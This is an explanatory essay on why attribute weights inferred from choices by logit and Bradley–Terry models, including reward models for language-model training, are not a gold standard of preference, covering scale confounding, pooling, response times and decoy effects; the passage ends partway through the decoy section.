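# Why weights inferred from choices are not a gold standard of preference

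## How attribute weights are inferred from choices

When people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, a statistical model can estimate how much each difference affected their choices. Transport planners use such models to forecast who will take a new train, market researchers use them to find out which features sell a product, and AI companies use them to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Researchers often take the estimates as the truth about a person's preferences and treat the person's own account as wrong if it differs.

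An attribute is a feature on which options differ, such as price, accuracy or length. An option's utility is a single number for how attractive the chooser finds it overall. A taste weight, w, is how much one unit of an attribute adds to utility. In the simplest version of the model, utility is the sum of each attribute's amount multiplied by its weight.

Suppose readers compare pairs of answers from an AI system. The answers differ in only two attributes, length and the number of correct facts, and readers prefer shorter answers with more correct facts. An analyst sees which answer readers choose in each pair and wants to know how many extra words they would accept for one more correct fact.

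### From utility to choices

Readers disagree about which of two answers is better, and the same reader may choose differently on another day. The model therefore adds a random term to each answer's utility and assumes that the reader picks the answer with the higher total. The random terms often reverse the order of two answers that are close in utility, but rarely do so when the answers are far apart. The share of comparisons that an answer wins therefore indicates the size of the gap. The method depends on this, because if utility alone decided, the better answer would win every time and the analyst would learn only the order.

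Economists call this a random utility model, though psychologists had the idea first. L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and R. Duncan Luce in 1959 treated individual choice as inherently probabilistic. Daniel McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for his work on such models, instead treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the random term to what the analyst cannot see, such as a person's unrecorded tastes, according to the background paper on the Nobel Prize (2018) site.

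The two readings lead to the same formula but imply different things about people. Suppose 100 readers each judge one pair of answers, and 73 pick the answer with the extra fact. Each reader might have a 73% chance of picking it, or 73 readers might always pick it while the other 27 never would. The model gives the extra fact the same weight in both cases, but in the second case that weight doesn't describe any individual reader.

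To get from the random terms to a usable formula, McFadden assumed that they are independent of one another and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that makes the algebra work out. The result is the logit model. Write V for an option's scaled utility, meaning its utility multiplied by a number λ (the scale) that grows as the noise shrinks. The probability of choosing option A from a set of options is then

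P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)) + exp(V(C)) + …]

With only two options this reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)]))

and, turned round,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = V(A) − V(B)

The left side of the last line is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that A is chosen and the probability that it is not. The equation makes the method practical because researchers can use it to calculate differences in utility from observed shares.

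The two-option formula is also called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It underlies most reward models, which are trained on human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, define it for language models as above, with an answer's reward in place of V. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses such scores.) *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same formula from the random utility model from economics, with Gumbel noise, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces current methods of preference training back to McFadden's logit.

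The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward as identifiable only through relative rewards.

### Working back from shares to weights

In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, the two answers are equally long but one has one more correct fact, and that answer wins 73 times. The analyst looks for the coefficient on correct facts that makes this result most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. A coefficient of 0.5 predicts 62 wins and gives the observed choices a log probability of about −60.9. A coefficient of 2 predicts 88 wins and gives −66.7. A coefficient of 1 predicts 73 wins and gives −58.3, the highest of the three. The exact optimum is ln(73/27), or about 0.99.

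This coefficient is the choice-derived weight, written b. If the model is right, b equals λ times w, so it depends on both how much the attribute matters and how consistently people choose. For facts, b is about 1. When two answers have the same number of facts but one is 100 words shorter, people choose the shorter one 62% of the time. Since ln(62/38) is 0.49, b for 100 fewer words is about 0.5.

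Dividing one weight by the other gives a trade-off ratio, the amount of one attribute that makes up for a unit of the other. A fact is worth 1 and 100 words are worth 0.5, so one correct fact makes up for 200 extra words. The two weights together predict comparisons that nobody has run yet:

| Answer A compared with answer B | Difference in scaled utility | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
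| One more fact, same length | 1.0 | 73% |
| Same facts, 100 words shorter | 0.5 | 62% |
| One more fact, 100 words longer | 0.5 | 62% |
| One more fact, 200 words longer | 0 | 50% |
| One more fact, 100 words shorter | 1.5 | 82% |
| Two more facts, same length | 2.0 | 88% |

In practice, analysts rarely have such tidy pairs. They let all the attributes vary at once and fit the weights together by logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Reward models have no list of attributes. A developer typically takes a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single score, so the model has no coefficient for "facts" or "length". The score still rises or falls with length, and analysts can measure by how much.

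### Units and ranges

The size of a weight depends on the unit its attribute is measured in, so b = 1 for facts and b = 0.5 for length don't mean that facts matter twice as much as length. Here length is measured in hundreds of words. If the analyst had counted single words, the same choices by the same readers would have given length a weight of 0.005, and facts would seem to matter two hundred times as much as length. If the analyst had counted thousands of words, length would have a weight of 5 and would seem to matter five times as much as facts.

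The trade-off ratio describes the same trade-off after a change of units, as long as the units are stated. One fact for 200 words is the same trade as one fact for 0.2 thousand words. Economists mostly report weights in this form, with money as one of the two attributes. The lecture notes in NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* define willingness to pay as "generally a ratio of coefficients". *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses this method to study language models choosing hotel rooms. The ratio of its logit coefficients for a harbour view and for price gives the amount in Hong Kong dollars that each model would pay for the better view. Unlike the bare coefficients, this amount can be compared with what human participants would pay. Willingness to pay was about twice the human figure for Gemini-3.1-Pro, three times for GPT-4o and four times for Llama 70B.

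People who want to say which attribute is "more important" usually take into account the range over which each attribute varies. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) follows the standard convention in market research, which divides the gap in utility between an attribute's best and worst levels by the sum of these gaps over all attributes. Suppose that the AI answers contain one to five correct facts and run from 100 to 500 words, and that utility changes by 1 per fact and by 0.5 per 100 words. The gap is 4 × 1 = 4 for facts and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for length, so facts get 67% of the importance. If some answers ran to 1,700 words, the gap for length would be 16 × 0.5 = 8, and facts would drop to 33% even though readers' preferences hadn't changed.

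Other studies account for the range before fitting. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which estimates how language models weigh attributes, divides each difference between options by the attribute's range, so a coefficient is the effect of going from one end of the range to the other. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) codes each attribute as low, medium or high, and one unit is one step on that scale, regardless of the size of the actual difference.

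A stated weight is the importance a person gives to an attribute when asked. Someone asked "How important is length to you?" must supply their own range of lengths, so their answer may differ from the inferred weight simply because the analyst had a different range in mind. Cash and Oppenheimer's participants had just seen the levels of each attribute when they answered, but opinion surveys often ask the question without giving any range.

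### Why choices became the benchmark

Choices have some advantages over statements. One is that choices can have consequences for the person choosing. In one of the studies by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between real movies and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked, whereas merely saying that one cares about good dialogue has no such consequence. Choices also force people to make trade-offs. A parent can rate every attribute of a school 9 on a scale from 1 to 9, but must give up some attributes when picking one school out of three. Models of choice have also made some successful forecasts. In the best-known example, which McFadden recalls in ACCESS Magazine, his team predicted that a new rail system around San Francisco would carry 6.3% of work trips, and it carried 6.2%.

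The main reason choices became the benchmark is that inferring weights from them doesn't require people to have self-insight. A person can choose consistently without knowing why. If people are poor at reporting what drives their decisions, a method that doesn't rely on those reports looks very attractive.

Psychologists in the 1970s had reasons to doubt people's explanations of their own judgments. In the most influential statement of this view, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people give a plausible cause, drawn from shared theories about what usually causes what. Their explanations are right only when the true cause happens to be salient and plausible. For instance, someone rating nightgowns is unlikely to suspect that a nightgown's position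 in the row affected the rating.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence on weights came from a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. In most of the studies it covered, clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality test scores, or stockbrokers assessed shares from indicators such as growth potential. (These were judgments rather than choices, but the logic is the same.) Researchers then regressed each expert's judgments on the indicators and compared the resulting weights with the ones the expert reported. They called the regression weights "objective" and the reported ones "subjective", implying that they trusted the regression weights more. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that all the studies that allowed the comparison had found "serious discrepancies".

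Nisbett and Wilson accepted this as fair, but they were more struck that almost all the studies had also found at least some correspondence. This was close to the only evidence they could find that people report such influences with any accuracy. They attributed the correspondence to training, since a clinician has learned which test scores should indicate which diagnosis and can recite the rule without introspection. To check this, they proposed asking a stockbroker to guess a neighbouring stockbroker's weights. If that guess predicts the guesser's own regression weights as well as the self-report does, introspection has added nothing.

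Recent results are more favorable to self-report, but they vary widely. Cash and Oppenheimer had people make 14 choices, each among three hypothetical high schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. Participants then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between stated and choice-derived weights was between .34 and .54, and the two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16% to 21% of the tasks. Morris and colleagues gave people 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies, with nine attributes each, and found average correlations from .57 to .86. Decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes expected .44. Morris and colleagues also ran a version of the check Nisbett and Wilson wanted. They paid observers to infer a chooser's weights from the chooser's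 choices, and found that choosers estimated their own weights better than the observers did.

The two groups of correlations are not directly comparable, because Cash and Oppenheimer correlated weights across people, one attribute at a time, while Morris and colleagues correlated them across attributes within each person. Unlike Cash and Oppenheimer, Morris and colleagues also fitted several models of choice to each person's decisions, and used the fits to infer both the person's weights and the rule the person had probably used. They did this because they believed earlier studies had wrongly assumed that everyone used the same rule. If they are right, some of what psychologists recorded as poor self-knowledge resulted from using a poor model of choice.

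### What a gold standard would have to be

A gold standard is a measure that people use to correct other measures, but that those measures cannot correct. If a reader says that facts matter to them far more than brevity, but their choices imply that they would give up a fact to save 200 words, the two measures conflict. An analyst who treated the inferred weights as a gold standard would conclude that the reader is mistaken about themselves, and would not question the 200-word figure.

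Much research takes this approach. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude from the gap between the two sets of weights that participants "did not know how much weight they had placed" on the attributes. Researchers now apply the same practice to language models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* fits a logistic regression to a model's choices and calls the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice the "revealed driver".

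Cash and Oppenheimer use the phrase "gold standard" only for the statistical technique with which they estimate utilities from choices. Even the best available technique can give an imperfect measure of what people value. To find out what perfect self-knowledge would look like in their data, they simulated respondents who applied a set of stated weights without error and always picked the school with the highest total. They then inferred weights from these choices in the usual way. The inferred weights correlated with the true ones at only .79 on average. Since the stated weights were the true ones by construction, the entire shortfall from a perfect correlation came from the inference. Cash and Oppenheimer sensibly use .79 as a ceiling for their human participants, who fell well below it.

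Some of that shortfall is ordinary sampling error. Fourteen choices are few for seven attributes, and even with the 100 comparisons in the example with AI answers, the weight on a fact is uncertain by about 0.4 either way. More comparisons would shrink this error, but they would not help if the model is wrong about how people choose. Inferring what someone values from a record of their choices depends on six assumptions.

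1. Noise is equal across the people and situations compared. As Hess and Train (2017) explain, people whose choices depend more on factors outside the model get smaller coefficients on everything inside it. A tired reader and a careful one might value facts equally and still come out with weights of 0.5 and 1.

2. An option's utility does not depend on what else is on offer. In the logit model, an answer with one more fact beats its rival by odds of 2.7 to 1, and these odds stay the same whatever third answer joins them. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, pointed out that most choice models treat relations among the options as irrelevant, although choosers who are unsure of their own weights may look to exactly those relations for a reason to choose.

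3. The chooser considered every option and every attribute that the analyst counts. A reader who never checks the facts will get a weight near zero on facts. That shows where the reader looked, and the reader may care about accuracy a great deal.

4. The chooser trades attributes off against each other. A ratio of 200 words to a fact makes sense only if enough brevity really can make up for a missing fact. Morris and colleagues found that a rule of full trade-offs best described only 40% of their participants, and in the home studies around half relied on a single attribute. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, which looks at choices between political candidates, shows that such differences in strategy can shape what the pooled data seem to imply about an attribute's importance.

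5. The trade-off behind the choice is stable and expresses what the person values. The logit formula contains nothing about value in this sense, since it only describes which option wins and how often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the point for AI training: many different rewards can account for the same choices, and a learned reward does not measure people's welfare without further assumptions.

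6. The recorded attributes, and not others correlated with them, moved the choice. Shorter answers may also be clearer, and readers who want clarity will then seem to want brevity. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe this as a basic difficulty of learning preferences from choices, because options typically differ in many ways at once and it is unclear which of the differences deserves the credit.

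## How consistency of choice gets mixed up with attribute weights

A choice-derived weight b is the product of the scale λ and the taste weight w, and choices alone never show how to split it. Take a reader whose utility for an AI answer is w₁ for each correct fact plus w₂ for every 100 words saved. The logit model multiplies differences in utility by λ, which is inversely proportional to the spread of the noise, so the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B are

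λw₁ × extra facts in A + λw₂ × hundreds of words saved by A

The coefficients an analyst can estimate are therefore b₁ = λw₁ and b₂ = λw₂. If λ is multiplied by any positive number c and both taste weights are divided by c, each coefficient is unchanged, because (cλ)(w/c) = λw. Every choice probability therefore stays the same, even for comparisons that nobody has run. For example, a reader with λ = 1 and w₁ = 1 picks the answer with the extra fact 73% of the time, and so does a reader with λ = 4 and w₁ = 0.25. More data would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate λ from the weights. Analysts often say they fix λ at 1, but as Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, this is another way of saying that they estimate only the product.

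### Two readers with the same trade-off ratio

Suppose one reader's choices give b = (1, 0.5), for a fact and for 100 fewer words, and another's give b = (2, 1). The second reader picks the answer with the extra fact 88% of the time, against 73% for the first, and picks the shorter answer 73% of the time, against 62%. It is tempting to conclude that the second reader cares more about both attributes. If the first reader has λ = 1 and w = (1, 0.5), all of these accounts of the second reader fit equally well:

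| Account of the second reader | λ | w for a fact | w for 100 fewer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes, half the noise | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same noise, cares twice as much about both | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cares half as much, a quarter of the noise | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both readers would accept 200 extra words for one more fact. Their tastes may be identical, and they may differ only in how consistently they choose.

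"Consistently" is slightly misleading here, because factors outside the model also lower λ. If a reader's choices depend heavily on tone, which the analyst didn't record, they can look noisy even when the reader chooses very carefully.

### Two groups that care about different things

Confusing λ with w doesn't change the ratio in the first example, but it may when an analyst pools people whose tastes differ. Suppose half of the readers care only about facts and half only about brevity, each with w = 1 for a unit of their attribute (one fact, or 100 fewer words). The fact group has λ = 3 and the brevity group has λ = 0.5.

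The analyst first runs comparisons in which the answers are equally long but one has an extra fact. The fact group picks that answer 95.3% of the time. The brevity group has no reason to prefer either answer and splits evenly. The pooled share is 72.6%, so the fitted weight for a fact is ln(72.6/27.4), or about 0.98. The analyst then runs comparisons in which one answer is 100 words shorter. The brevity group picks it 62.2% of the time and the fact group splits evenly. The pooled share is 56.1%, so the fitted weight is about 0.25. The analyst would report that an extra fact matters to readers about four times as much as cutting 100 words, although the groups are equally large and each has the same taste weight for its own attribute.

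The 4-to-1 figure isn't even a stable property of these readers. It depends on which comparisons the analyst happened to run:

| Comparisons | Words that one fact seems to be worth |
|---|---|
| One attribute at a time, one unit apart | about 400 |
| One attribute at a time, two units apart | about 230 |
| One more fact against extra length, with the length raised until choices split evenly | 600 |

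The figure falls in the second row because the fact group already chooses the answer with one extra fact 95% of the time. A second extra fact can only raise that share to just under 100%, so the fitted weight per fact drops, while the brevity group still has plenty of room to respond to a bigger difference. Checking the predictions wouldn't reveal the problem to the analyst either. When one answer has an extra fact and the other is 100 words shorter, the weights of 0.98 and 0.25 predict that about 67% of choices will go to the answer with the extra fact, which is almost exactly right.

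One objection is that calling the two groups' concerns equal assumes that utilities can be compared across people, which the choices don't support. The choices fit equally well if both groups have λ = 1, the fact group has w = 3 and the brevity group has w = 0.5, in which case the fact group cares more. Someone who thinks comparing utility between people is meaningless can't call the 4-to-1 ratio a distortion, because on that view there is no true ratio to distort. But then the ratio can't be a gold standard for what "readers" value either. Reading pooled weights as a measure of how much people care requires an assumption from outside the choice data.

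### Can a better model separate the two?

Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned that few marketing researchers recognized that the unit of utility in a logit model is inversely related to the variance of the noise, so noisier choices produce smaller coefficients. An analyst who finds bigger coefficients in one city than in another therefore can't conclude that tastes differ. A common remedy is to fit the two data sets together, multiply all the coefficients of one of them by a common factor, and test whether the fit is much worse than with separate coefficients. If it isn't, the analyst concludes that the two groups share their tastes and differ only in noise.

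Noise is harder to deal with when it varies from person to person in ways that no recorded characteristic explains. Researchers usually model differences between people with mixed logit, which gives each person their own coefficients and estimates how these vary across the population. Some researchers suspected that much of this apparent variation in taste was really variation in noise. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) built a model to capture both, in which each person has a set of taste weights and a multiplier that scales all of them up or down together. The version published in a journal in 2010 compares the model with simpler ones on 10 data sets. Many later researchers took the estimated spread of the multiplier as a measure of how much people differ in consistency.

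Hess and Rose objected in 2012 that the multiplier doesn't measure consistency of choice, and Hess and Train extended the argument in 2017. If people differ in noise, some will have large coefficients on every attribute and others small ones, so the coefficients will correlate across people. But coefficients correlate for many other reasons. Hess and Train mention anglers who care more than most people about both the fish stocks and the scenery at a site. With 10 attributes there are 45 correlations between pairs of coefficients, and the usual version of the generalized model represents them all with a single parameter. That parameter captures as much of the correlation as it can, whether or not noise is the cause. A mixed logit with all 45 correlations is more flexible, but it can't show how much of any correlation comes from noise. A correlation of 0.3 between two coefficients might be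 the sum of a positive effect of noise, a positive link between the two tastes and a negative link that partly offsets them.

Hess and Rose demonstrated the problem on 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. They first assumed, as many researchers do, that coefficients are normally distributed. Adding a random multiplier for each person to a model with correlated tastes improved the log-likelihood by about 307 points, an enormous gain for one extra parameter. Researchers had typically read such gains as evidence that people differ in noise. But a normal variable times a lognormal multiplier can take more shapes than a normal variable alone, and that might explain the gain. So they repeated the exercise with lognormal coefficients, where the multiplier adds no new shape because the product of two lognormals is also lognormal.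 The model with uncorrelated tastes and a multiplier reached a log-likelihood of −9,326.45, and the model with correlated tastes and no multiplier reached −9,326.70. These are the same model written in two ways, and the small difference is simulation error. One version attributes the correlation to noise and the other to taste, and we can't tell from the choices which is right.

The argument is persuasive, and Hess and Rose note that Fiebig and colleagues had already conceded that their model can be read as simply allowing more flexible distributions. The critics don't deny that people differ in how noisy their choices are. They also accept that an analyst can tie λ to something observable, such as the difficulty of the task, or estimate it jointly with other measurements, such as signs of how engaged a respondent was. (A developer can likewise give a lower λ to comparisons suspected of bias.)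 These approaches add outside information, but Hess and Rose warn that the estimated scale may still pick up differences in taste.

### Conclusions that depend on the baseline

The common remedy for comparing groups can also mislead. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two samples of 5,000 people choosing among options with four attributes. Sample A responded to all four attributes, while sample B was noisier and responded to only two. A test correctly rejected equal coefficients across the samples, but once it allowed for a common scale factor, it no longer detected a difference (p = 0.9995). An analyst would have concluded that B had the same tastes as A and was merely less consistent, even though their tastes differed on two of the four attributes.

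To report such a joint model, the analyst has to pick one sample as the baseline and set its λ to 1. All four attributes were statistically significant with A as the baseline, but only two were with B, even though the model, its fit and its predictions were identical. Significance changes because the scale factor is an estimate, so multiplying A's coefficients by it to get B's carries its uncertainty over to B's. If the analyst knew the factor exactly, each coefficient and its standard error would shrink in the same proportion, and significance would not change.

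The same thing happened with a real survey of 52 members of fishing organizations in Chile, who picked the most and least important reasons not to monitor their fishing grounds. The fitted model divided respondents into a more consistent quarter and a less consistent three quarters. It also let "most important" and "least important" choices differ in noise, which gave four possible baselines. Measured against a reference reason, three of the other six reasons were significant under one baseline, one was significant under each of two others, and none were significant under the last. The sample was small and one of the coefficients was very imprecise, but a reader who saw only the results under the first baseline would think the fishers as a whole had clear views on several reasons, when the evidence for that came mostly from a quarter of them. Davis and colleagues recommend publishing the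 rescaled coefficients for every group. That is sensible, though they also write that models with separate classes for taste and scale effectively separate the two, which Hess and Train deny.

Health researchers face the same problem when they compare what patient groups want from a treatment. In *Scale heterogeneity in healthcare discrete choice experiments*, Vass, Wright and colleagues (2018) caution that apparent differences between subgroups may reflect taste, consistency or both. The confusion has evidently persisted, since *Taste or Scale?* (*Medical Decision Making*, 2026) starts from the same concern.

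### More noise or less value?

The confusion also affects comparisons of the same people at different times. Suppose a reader picks the answer with the extra fact 73% of the time when they need it today, but 62% when they need it next week. The coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5. Salisbury and Feinberg (2010), in *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research*, warned that analysts who assume constant noise can mistake such a change for a real effect on preferences. Their experiment suggested that choices made for the future may be noisier.

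Hutchinson, Zauberman and Meyer (2009) replied to that work in a commentary, *On the Interpretation of Temporal Inflation Parameters in Stochastic Models of Judgment*, that the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. People often value things less when they have to wait for them. If waiting halves those values and leaves the noise unchanged, choice probabilities change exactly as they would if the noise doubled and the values stayed the same. They credit Salisbury and Feinberg with stating their assumption carefully, but expect some readers to overlook it.

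Ratings could distinguish the two explanations. If noise grows with delay, people's ratings of how strongly they prefer one option should become more scattered. If value shrinks, the average ratings should move closer together and the scatter should stay the same. Hutchinson and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier papers whose participants had given both choices and ratings, and found no consistent support for growing noise. The test assumes that people evaluate options the same way when rating as when choosing, which isn't always true. Hutchinson and colleagues also argue that neither explanation is enough, because delay seems to reduce the value of some attributes more than others. If so, delay also changes the ratios between weights.

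### When ratios are safe

The standard reply to the scale problem is to report ratios of coefficients. A scale λ common to both attributes cancels: b₁/b₂ = (λw₁)/(λw₂) = w₁/w₂. This works for a single person choosing under constant conditions, if the logit model is correctly specified. An analyst can then learn that a reader would accept 200 extra words for one more fact without knowing how consistently the reader chooses.

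The cancellation requires the same λ on both attributes. If a delay, or difficulty in judging facts, halves the coefficient on facts and leaves the coefficient on length unchanged, the estimated number of extra words a reader will accept for one more fact falls from 200 to 100. The cancellation also requires utility to be linear in the attributes, as Hess and Train note for price. If the first 100 extra words annoy a reader less than the next 100, no single number describes the trade-off between facts and length.

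Pooling readers' choices distorts the inferred ratio even when all the readers have the same one. Suppose they all have w = (1, 0.5), so a fact is worth 200 words, but half have λ = 3 and half have λ = 0.5. If each comparison varies one attribute by one unit, the pooled weights are about 1.31 and 0.80, which makes a fact worth only 164 words. This happens because the more consistent readers' choice rates are again nearer the 100% ceiling for facts than for length. An analyst can recover the 200 words by offering one more fact against extra length and finding the length at which choices split evenly, because an indifferent reader splits evenly at any λ. When tastes differ as well, even this method fails to recover a ratio that anyone holds. In the earlier example it gave 600 words, though the fact group would accept any length and the brevity group would accept none.

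Models that let people differ don't automatically separate consistency of choice from attribute weights. In the Danish data, the plain logit model gave a value of 37.91 kroner for an hour of travel time. A model that let people differ only in noise fitted far better but gave a value of 8.65 kroner, although differences in noise alone should not change the ratio of the time coefficient to the price coefficient. Hess and Rose think the multiplier representing noise may have absorbed differences in taste. Some researchers estimate the distribution of willingness to pay directly and believe this removes the effect of noise from their results. Hess and Train reply that the price coefficient still reflects the noise. They add that if the assumed distribution of that coefficient includes zero, average willingness to pay is undefined, because the model then divides by numbers arbitrarily close to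 zero.

Even a reliable ratio doesn't measure absolute importance. Both readers in the first example trade a fact for 200 words, but one may care passionately about AI answers and the other hardly at all.

### What response times can add

So far we have assumed that the shape of the noise is known and only its size is uncertain. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that without any assumption about the shape, choices don't even show which of two options a person prefers, meaning which has the higher average utility for them. In the logit model, the noise is symmetric, so the option chosen more than half the time has the higher average utility. If the noise is asymmetric, that option can have the lower average utility.

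In their example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The person's attitude to risk fluctuates, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. On those occasions they prefer it by at most 0.83 units of utility, but on the others they prefer the gamble by up to 2.31. On average, they prefer the gamble by 0.05. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly infer that they prefer the sure payment.

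Response times help because people usually decide faster when the options are further apart. When a reader compares the same two answers many times, the analyst can count how often each was chosen within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If A is ahead at every cut-off, the analyst can match each choice of B with a choice of A that was at least as fast. In each pair, the utility gap in favor of A was at least as large as the gap in favor of B, so A has at least as high an average utility, whatever the shape of the noise. The criterion can hold even if choices of B are somewhat faster on average, provided that A is chosen often enough. In the gambling example, where the symmetric model gives the wrong answer, this criterion would give no verdict, because the fastest decisions would all favor the gamble while the sure payment would lead in the final count.

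The method itself assumes that decision time falls as the utility gap grows, in the same way whichever option wins. The analyst doesn't need to know the exact relation, and some independent noise in the timings does no harm, but impulsive choices can break the pattern. If one also assumes that noise in the utility gap is symmetric, response times can show which of two options a person prefers even if the person has only compared each of them with a third. If that noise also has the same distribution for every pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can calculate how often the person would choose each option. None of this measures λ and w separately in absolute terms. Doubling every utility gap, noise included, would leave both the choices and the timings unchanged if people took as long to resolve the doubled gap as the original.

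*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward models. A single comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so the method uses other signs of preference strength, such as how quickly the annotator decided. Because some annotators are faster than others, it ranks comparisons by speed only within groups, such as those judged by one annotator. It then trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster decisions. A comparison without timing data contributes the same as it would in Bradley–Terry training.

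With simulated response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match the accuracy of ordinary training. It did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a data set of judgments by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the timings were uninformative because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it. Using annotators' own ratings of strength, "slight" or "clear", raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points. Ranking comparisons by how far four annotators agreed worked best, raising the score by 3.0 points. But agreement is a doubtful measure of how much anyone cares, since four people can all have the same faint preference. Response times are therefore a well-founded remedy in theory, but they have not yet worked convincingly on real data for training language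 models.

### Weights that sum to one

Developers often remove the ambiguity by requiring a user's taste weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, do this to personalize language models. They infer a user's reward weights from pairwise choices and use them as the proportions for merging a set of models, each trained to score well on a different reward. Their choice rule uses a temperature τ = 1/λ, so the same ambiguity arises between w and τ. Once the weights have to sum to one, only one pair of w and τ fits. λ is then the sum of the coefficients, and each taste weight is its coefficient divided by λ.

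For the reader with b = (1, 0.5), this gives λ = 1.5 and w = (0.67, 0.33). For the reader with b = (2, 1), it gives λ = 3 and the same w. The rule attributes the whole difference between the two readers to consistency. It would do so even if the second reader cared twice as much about both attributes, because it makes the weights sum to 1 for everyone. The two-group example implicitly used the same rule by setting w = 1 for each group.

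The resulting split also depends on units, as bare weights do. In that example, counting length in single words would turn the brevity group's λ of 0.5 into 0.005. The fact group, with its λ of 3, would then seem 600 times as consistent as the brevity group instead of six times. Shen and colleagues standardize each reward by its spread in a sample of outputs. This makes the units uniform, but the split then depends on which outputs are in the sample.

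None of this does much harm for their purpose, because merging requires only proportions. With 100 comparisons per simulated user, the personalized models beat an equal-weight merge in 64% to 92% of decided judgments, depending on the task. But the weights would be the wrong input for deciding whose wishes should count for more when users disagree. A user who barely cares which summary they get and a user who cares a great deal receive the same weights if they care about the attributes in the same proportions.

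## Decoy and compromise effects

The logit model gives each option a utility that depends only on that option's own attributes. Experiments with decoys are the best-known evidence against this assumption. A decoy is an extra option that hardly anyone picks but that changes how often people pick each of the others. Adding one therefore changes the weights an analyst infers from those choices, even though the two options being compared have not changed.

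### Two rules about adding an option

The logit formula implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. A third option can take buyers from both, but only in proportion to their shares. A weaker rule, regularity, requires only that adding an option never raises another option's share. All random utility models obey regularity (Castillo, 2017, *The attraction effect and its explanations*).

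Independence can fail even when no one's tastes change. Suppose half of all shoppers always buy A and half always buy B. The shop adds a near-copy of A, and A's buyers split evenly between the two. The shares become 25% for A, 25% for the copy and 50% for B, so the odds of A over B fall from 1:1 to 1:2. Psychologists call this the similarity effect, and a model that lets tastes differ between people can account for it. But no mixture of fixed tastes can raise an option's share when the menu grows, so a violation of regularity is much stronger evidence that the menu itself affects how people evaluate the options.

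In the attraction effect, an option gains share when a decoy is added that is inferior to it but not to its rival. If the option's share rises above what it was without the decoy, the effect breaks both regularity and independence. In the compromise effect, an option gains when adding a new option makes it the middle one. Simonson, who predicted this effect, defined it as a gain relative to the existing rival, which breaks independence. He left open whether the middle option's own share would rise, because the new option might also take some of its buyers. The compromise effect breaks regularity only if that share rises.

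### What a decoy does to the weights

Suppose A is one unit better than B on quality and one unit worse on price, and shoppers split 50:50. Write b(quality) for the weight on a unit of quality and b(price) for the weight on a unit of lower price. Then

b(quality) − b(price) = ln(50/50) = 0

and the two attributes seem to matter equally. The shop now adds a decoy with the same quality as A and a price one unit worse than A's. It is inferior to A but not to B, since it still has better quality than B. The shares become 60% for A, 38% for B and 2% for the decoy, and the gap between the weights is now ln(60/38), or about 0.46. If the decoy sits beside B instead, with B's price and one unit less quality, the gap reverses.

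| Menu | A | B | Decoy | b(quality) − b(price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | – | 0 |
| Decoy inferior only to A | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.46 |
| Decoy inferior only to B | 38% | 60% | 2% | −0.46 |

An analyst who saw only one of the larger menus would notice nothing wrong. With the decoy beside A, the shares of A and the decoy give b(price) = ln(60/2) = 3.40, so b(quality) is 3.86, and these two weights reproduce all three shares exactly. The problem appears only when the analyst compares menus. The same weights predict a 61:39 split between A and B alone, but the actual split is 50:50. Using trade-off ratios instead of weights doesn't remove the problem, because one unit of quality seems to be worth 1.13 units of price in this menu and 0.88 in the other larger menu.

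### The founding experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. They took pairs of products, each better on one of two attributes, and added a third product that was inferior in every respect to one of the pair but not to the other. By Simonson's account, the addition made people more likely to choose the product that was better than the third in every respect, which violated regularity.

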